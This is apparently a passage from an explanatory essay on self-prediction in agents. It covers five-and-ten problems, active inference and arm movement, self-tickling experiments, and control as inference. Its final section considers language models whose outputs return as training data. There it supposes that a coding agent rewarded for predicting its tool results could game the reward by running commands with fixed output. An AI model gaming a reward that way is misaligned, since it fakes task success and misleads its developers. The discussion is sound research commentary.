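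The five-and-ten agent doesn't fit her account of what goes wrong, because its prediction and its apparent reasons agree. It expects to take the 5 and thinks the 5 is better. Its prediction has distorted its estimate of what taking the 10 would be worth, while the person considering adoption can still judge what life without the child would be like.

### What a self-predicting planner can take from the dispute

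Self-AIXI can plan around its own predicted later actions without violating Levi's thesis, which covers only the options an agent is choosing among now. Levi himself concludes that choosing a complete plan at the start is not equivalent to making its choices one at a time. Self-AIXI is also consistent with Spohn's point, because it doesn't use the probability it gives its next action when choosing that action.

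But Self-AIXI needs that probability to update its self-model after each action, so Spohn is wrong to call it useless. The betting argument is weak for such an agent, because a designer can read the probability from the self-model without offering the agent any bets.

The transparency thesis has little force here either. Liu and Price tie it to an agent that takes responsibility for its choices, and they accept that a person and a predicting phone could form an "extended agent" to which the thesis doesn't apply. Self-AIXI's separate self-model is much like the phone. Hieronymi's distinction is more useful. The robot that learned to avoid the irradiated room was right to plan around its later behaviour, because the radiation took away its control. The swimmer on the island planned around a choice in the same way, even though it would have controlled that choice.

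Levi's paper is most useful to such a planner for its account of which decision theories are compatible with his thesis. In these theories, the agent assigns probabilities to the consequences of each option but not to the options themselves. An environment model has this form, whereas a joint model must calculate the probabilities of consequences by dividing by the probability of the action. An agent with a sound environment model alongside its self-model can be certain that it will take the $10 and still know that taking the $5 would get it $5.

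## Moving an arm by predicting the movement

In the five-and-ten problem, the belief "I will take the 5" makes itself true, and the agent misses out on the 10. Active inference, a theory of the brain associated mainly with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, holds that self-fulfilling beliefs normally cause movement. To raise an arm, the brain predicts what the raised arm will feel like, and reflexes in the spinal cord then move the arm until the feeling matches the prediction.

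*Predictions not commands* (Adams, Shipp and Friston, 2012) explains that the brain can remove a mismatch between its prediction and a sensation in two ways. It can change the prediction to fit the sensation, which is perception, or change the sensation to fit the prediction, which is action. The theory merges perception and action more completely than any of the artificial agents described so far, because one model and one measure of error drive both.

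### From 0 to 30 degrees

Suppose an arm hangs at 0 degrees and the brain predicts that it is at 30. Let s be the angle that the muscles and joints report, p the predicted angle and μ the angle the brain currently believes. Perception and action both reduce a quantity called free energy. In this simple case, leaving out constants, it is

F = ½ × πₛ × (s − μ)² + ½ × πₚ × (μ − p)²

The weights πₛ and πₚ are precisions, which measure the brain's confidence in the sensation and in the prediction. In general, free energy is an upper limit on surprise, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the brain's model assigns to its sensations. Adams and colleagues explain that an organism can't calculate its surprise directly, but it can lower the upper limit.

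Perception changes μ. Free energy is lowest when the belief is the average of the two angles, weighted by precision:

μ = (πₛ × s + πₚ × p) / (πₛ + πₚ)

If the brain is equally confident in the sensation of 0 degrees and the prediction of 30 degrees, the belief settles at (0 + 30)/2 = 15 degrees. If the brain cuts its confidence in the sensation to one ninth of its confidence in the prediction, the belief settles at (0 + 9 × 30)/10 = 27 degrees.

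Action changes s, which appears only in the first term of the formula, so the reflex reduces free energy by moving the arm towards the believed angle. The table shows the two processes in turn, with πₚ set to 1.

| Stage | Equal confidence: arm, belief, F | Sensory confidence of one ninth: arm, belief, F |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0°, 30°, 450 | 0°, 30°, 50 |
| Belief adjusts | 0°, 15°, 225 | 0°, 27°, 45 |
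| Arm moves | 15°, 15°, 112.5 | 27°, 27°, 4.5 |
| Belief adjusts again | 15°, 22.5°, 56.25 | 27°, 29.7°, 0.45 |

In the theory, both processes run continuously. If the prediction of 30 degrees lasted forever, the arm would reach that angle in either column. But the prediction behind a movement is brief, so an arm that responds too weakly doesn't complete the movement.

Brown, Adams and colleagues (2013), in *Active inference, sensory attenuation and illusions*, simulated this with a short push in place of an arm movement. When confidence in prediction and sensation was balanced, the push reached about half its maximum strength. It grew stronger as sensory confidence fell, and nearly vanished when sensory confidence stayed too high. (The paper isn't quite consistent, because it uses the same setting to illustrate both balance and a near-total failure to move.) Brown and colleagues conclude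 that the brain has to reduce its confidence in its senses to move at all. They suggest this is why athletes who concentrate on their own movements sometimes can't perform them.

While the arm is still at 0 degrees, the belief that it is at 27 is false, and low sensory confidence stops the evidence from correcting it. The imitator in the prize-or-frog game also held a false belief about the result of its action. Unlike the brain's belief, which a reflex connects to the arm, the imitator's belief had no connection to the location of the prize.

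This theory answers the four questions as follows. The brain records and predicts what its movements feel like, but it doesn't need a record of the commands to its muscles. The agent that Brown and colleagues simulate doesn't represent its own reflexes. It attributes each sensation to an internal or an external cause. It treats the sensations of its own movement as evidence, but gives them less weight than usual while it moves. It doesn't sample an action or pick the one with the highest score, because the reflex responds to the prediction error.

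### A copy of each command

The older account separates action from perception. The brain works out the muscle command needed to reach a desired position. It sends a copy of that command, called an efference copy, to a component called a forward model, which predicts the sensations the movement should cause. The brain then subtracts this prediction from what it senses and attributes the remainder to the outside world. If a hand feels 5 units of pressure and the forward model predicted 4, the brain attributes the remaining unit to an outside source.

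A forward model is a kind of environment model. In active inference, there is no motor command to copy, because the brain sends down a prediction of sensations. The spinal cord then turns the error between predicted and actual sensations into muscle contractions.

Adams and colleagues argue that if the motor system sends down predictions, its descending connections should resemble those in the visual system, which carry predictions down from higher areas. The descending visual connections spread more widely, for example, than the ascending ones that carry errors, and they mostly modulate the cells they reach instead of driving them. Adams and colleagues find that the descending motor connections are similar, apart from a partial exception in the layers of cortex where they start. They also cite experiments in which half a second of electrical stimulation to a monkey's motor cortex moved its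 arm to a particular place, wherever the arm had started. This suggests that the signal specifies a destination, since the muscle commands needed to get there would depend on the starting position. But the stimulation is artificial and may override the normal activity of those cells, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

Active inference is meant to spare the brain from working out which command will move the arm to a given position. That calculation is difficult because many combinations of muscle contractions lead to the same position, so there is no single answer. *Embodied skillful performance* argues that replacing commands with predictions "only apparently solves" this problem. Something must still turn a predicted feeling into the right contractions, and in active inference reflexes do this.

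### Why people can't tickle themselves

People feel a touch less strongly when they cause it themselves. On the older account, this is because the brain predicts the touch from its own command and subtracts that prediction from the sensation. On the active-inference account, it is because the brain has reduced its confidence in touch in general so that it can move.

*Spatio-temporal prediction modulates the perception of self-produced stimuli* (Blakemore, Frith and Wolpert, 1999) tested the first explanation with two robots. Participants moved one robot with their left hand, and the second copied the movement and stroked their right palm. They rated this touch as less tickly, less intense and less pleasant than the same touch from a robot acting alone.

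*The Cerebellum Contributes to Somatosensory Cortical Activity during Self-Produced Tactile Stimulation* (Blakemore, Wolpert and Frith, 1999) describes how the experimenters then altered the link between the robots. They delayed the touch by 0, 100, 200 or 300 milliseconds, and the tickly rating rose steadily between 0 and 200. They also turned the stroke 30, 60 or 90 degrees from the direction of the hand's movement, and the rating rose with the angle. The left hand made the same movement each time and the right palm received the same touch, so a general loss of sensitivity would not explain the difference. The brain seems to predict when the touch will come and in which direction.

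*Rapid learning and unlearning of predicted sensory delays in self-generated touch* (Kilteni, Houborg and Ehrsson, 2019) showed that people can relearn this timing. Thirty participants tapped a sensor with their right index finger, which made a device tap their left. After 500 taps with no added delay, an immediate tap felt weaker than one received at rest, but a tap delayed by 100 milliseconds did not. After 500 taps with the delay, the immediate tap felt stronger than before and the delayed tap felt weaker.

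Another thirty participants used a pair of robots to stroke their own forearms, once without a delay and once with a delay of 150 milliseconds, and said which stroke was more ticklish. The median participant chose the delayed stroke 80% of the time after practice without a delay, and 60% after practice with one. The means fell less, from 73% to 65%, and the result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.046). The tapping experiment is stronger evidence, because Kilteni and colleagues repeated it with new participants and found that the effect grew with practice.

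These results are hard to explain with the model that Brown and colleagues simulate. Its sensory confidence depends on the force the agent is producing, and that force fades over about 400 milliseconds. A touch delayed by 100 milliseconds would still arrive while confidence was low, so the model should dull it too. The simulation also has no mechanism for learning a new delay.

Other findings are difficult for subtraction. Brown and colleagues list several:

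- Movement also dulls touches applied by an experimenter, which the person's own commands can't predict.
- The dulling can begin up to 400 milliseconds before the movement starts.
- It can occur when a movement should have produced a touch but didn't, although the prediction was then wrong.

They also point out that an error signal corrects a percept and is not itself the percept, so it isn't clear why a small error should feel like a weak touch. A later experiment, *The human tickle response and mechanisms of self-tickle suppression*, found that people's own movement dulled a touch they weren't causing. When they tickled themselves while someone else was tickling them, they gave lower ticklishness ratings and took longer to laugh.

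A 2013 news article, *Tickling yourself is impossible even in another's shoes*, describes an experiment in which people couldn't tickle themselves even when fooled into thinking someone else was doing it. The article presents this as a challenge to the forward-model account. But the participants' brains were still issuing the commands, and could have used a copy of each command to predict the touch whatever the participants believed.

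The studies are harder to compare because they don't all concern the same sensation. *The extraordinary enigma of ordinary tickle behavior* recommends that researchers report whether they are studying gargalesis, the rough tickling that makes people laugh, or knismesis, the light tickle of a feather. The robot experiments used light strokes, while the experiment on laughter used gargalesis.

On balance, the delay experiments favour a prediction tied to the particular movement, and the dulling of other people's touches shows that a more general process is also involved. Neither result establishes whether the signal sent to the muscles is a command or a prediction. An active-inference model also predicts the sensations of touch, so it could include learned timing.

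Brown and colleagues have a better case in the force-matching task. A device presses on a participant's finger, and the participant then tries to reproduce the force by pressing on the finger directly. People usually press too hard. In the simulation, the agent reports the lower end of its 90% confidence interval as the felt force. If it estimates an outside force at 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, it reports 0.84. If its own pressing raises the standard deviation to 0.3, it has to press with a force of 1.33 to report 0.84 again. The simulated results closely resemble the human ones, but they depend on the assumption that uncertain forces feel weaker, and Brown and colleagues acknowledge that there is little direct evidence for this.

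People with schizophrenia match the force more accurately. To imitate this, Brown and colleagues kept the simulated agent's sensory confidence high and increased its confidence in its predictions about 55-fold, so that it could still move. The agent now judged the forces correctly, but when it pressed its finger on its hand, it wrongly inferred that something was also pushing the hand against the finger. A movement starts only if the sensed force is less than the predicted one. Because the agent was confident in both, it could reconcile them only by inferring an opposing force. As in self-delusion, the agent's own action led it to a false belief about the world, but here the cause was too much confidence in its senses.

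### Goals written as predictions

*Active inference, communication and hermeneutics* describes a movement as starting from the belief that we will carry it out. The main objection is that this confuses what an agent wants with what it believes. An agent should change a belief that doesn't match the world, but it should try to change the world when the world doesn't match a desire.

Adams and colleagues accept the substitution. In their theory, prior beliefs about desired movements replace the cost functions that other theories of motor control minimise. The theory still distinguishes wanting from believing, because errors in predicting what the eyes see correct the prediction, while errors in predicting a limb's position make the limb move. As in the arm example, precision determines how much the evidence changes the belief.

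This reply works for an arm that can reach 30 degrees, but less well when an agent wants something it doubts it will achieve. Suppose someone carrying a full glass past a laptop thinks there is a one in five chance of spilling it. The brain can't use a single probability both to control the hand and to decide whether to move the laptop first. It should predict a dry table with near certainty to keep the hand steady, but it needs the one in five estimate to make the decision. *Active inference and speech motor control* notes that researchers still debate whether perception and action share one set of predictions.

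One solution is to keep preferences outside the model of the world, as in control as inference. The designer adds an imaginary event, "success", whose probability rises with reward, and asks which actions are likely given success. Baltieri and colleagues note that models of behaviour connect to this approach once someone weights future observations by how desirable they are.

The calculation still has to avoid the mistake of the return-conditioned models. Take the earlier choice between a safe 5 points and a gamble that pays 10 one time in ten, and let the probability of success be e^(r − 10) for a reward r. If both actions are equally likely beforehand, ordinary conditioning gives

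P(gamble | success) ≈ 0.1 / (0.1 + e^(−5)) ≈ 94%

The inference has changed the probabilities of outcomes in the world as well as the agent's action. The usual correction holds the world's probabilities fixed and lets only the action probabilities change. The agent then maximises its average reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices varied, which gives the safe action a probability of e^5/(e^5 + e^1), or about 98%. So even a method that turns control into inference works better when it treats actions and percepts differently.

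The other way out is to use two distributions and one objective. In *Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization* (Hafner and colleagues, 2020), the actual distribution A describes what the agent and its world produce, and the target distribution T describes what they should produce. Both cover the agent's inputs o and its internal variables x, which include its representations and actions. The agent reduces the relative entropy between the two:

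D[A(x, o) ‖ T(x, o)] = D[A(o) ‖ T(o)] + average of D[A(x | o) ‖ T(x | o)]

The last term is never negative, so the whole expression is an upper limit on the mismatch between the inputs the agent gets and the inputs it should get. *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) explains how one formula covers both perception and action. The agent cannot change past inputs, so it can only improve its representations of them. Future inputs depend on its actions, so the target works as a goal for them.

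Hafner and colleagues contrast matching a target distribution with active inference, which makes the inputs as probable as possible. Suppose the target gives an arm angle of 30 degrees a probability of 70% and an angle of 20 degrees 30%. An agent that maximises the average log-probability of its inputs always goes to 30. An agent that minimises divergence goes to 30 only 70% of the time, because this brings the divergence to zero, while always going there leaves it at −ln 0.7, or about 0.36. A designer who uses divergence must therefore specify how often each outcome should occur, as well as which is better. *Understanding the Origin of Information-Seeking Exploration in Probabilistic Objectives for Control* (2021) calls these the evidence objective and the divergence objective, and shows that Hafner and colleagues' framework can link them.

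*Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (Kenny, 2025) separates active inference from the free energy principle and treats both perception and action as minimising a divergence under constraints. The method doesn't need expected free energy, the score most versions of active inference use to compare plans. The quantity it minimises is the same as free energy for perception, but for action it differs from an expected free energy by an entropy term, which depends on how spread out the probabilities are.

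These frameworks answer the objection by separating the target from the forecast. The person with the glass can then aim for a dry table and still expect a spill one time in five. This concedes part of the objection, because the agent again has one component for what it wants and another for what it believes, although both are now probabilities.

### Language models whose text comes back to them

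Some AI safety researchers have argued that language models will become active-inference systems. A language model learns by reducing its prediction error. It also acts, because people publish what it writes and some of that text ends up in later models' training data. While training is rare and uses old data, the model can't perceive the effects of its actions. Web access and more frequent training return its outputs to it sooner. They argue that models will then learn more about themselves, and that training will start to favour computations that reduce error by changing the text in the world.

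The argument holds even if the model has no goals. Suppose a model explains a formula one way 60% of the time and another way 40% of the time, and readers are twice as likely to repeat the first explanation when they see it. If the next model learns only from what readers repeated, it will use the first explanation 1.2/(1.2 + 0.4) = 75% of the time, and its successor will use it about 86% of the time. The text also becomes easier to predict, as its average surprise falls from 0.67 to 0.56 and then 0.41.

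But in this example the readers choose which explanation to repeat. If they repeated both at the same rate, the shares would stay at 60% and 40% on average, just as the bandit agent learned nothing on average from its own actions. Ordinary training treats each text as fixed and doesn't reward a model for making later text more predictable. The loop can therefore strengthen whatever people like to copy, without the model acting to reduce its own error.

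The researchers called the predicted consequences speculative and reported no experiment. Language-model agents now read the results of their own commands within a session, so part of the loop has closed. The planted-error experiments show that a model's past text can pull its later answers in the same direction, but they don't show the model making the outside world more predictable. In the padlock game, a small model that trained on its own results became much better at forecasting them but opened hardly any more locks, so it did little to make the world fit its beliefs.

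A direct test would let a model choose between two equally useful actions, one with predictable results and one without, and check whether faster feedback made it prefer the predictable one. Developers could also create that preference by accident. If they rewarded a coding agent for accurately predicting its tool results, it could score well by running commands that always print the same thing.
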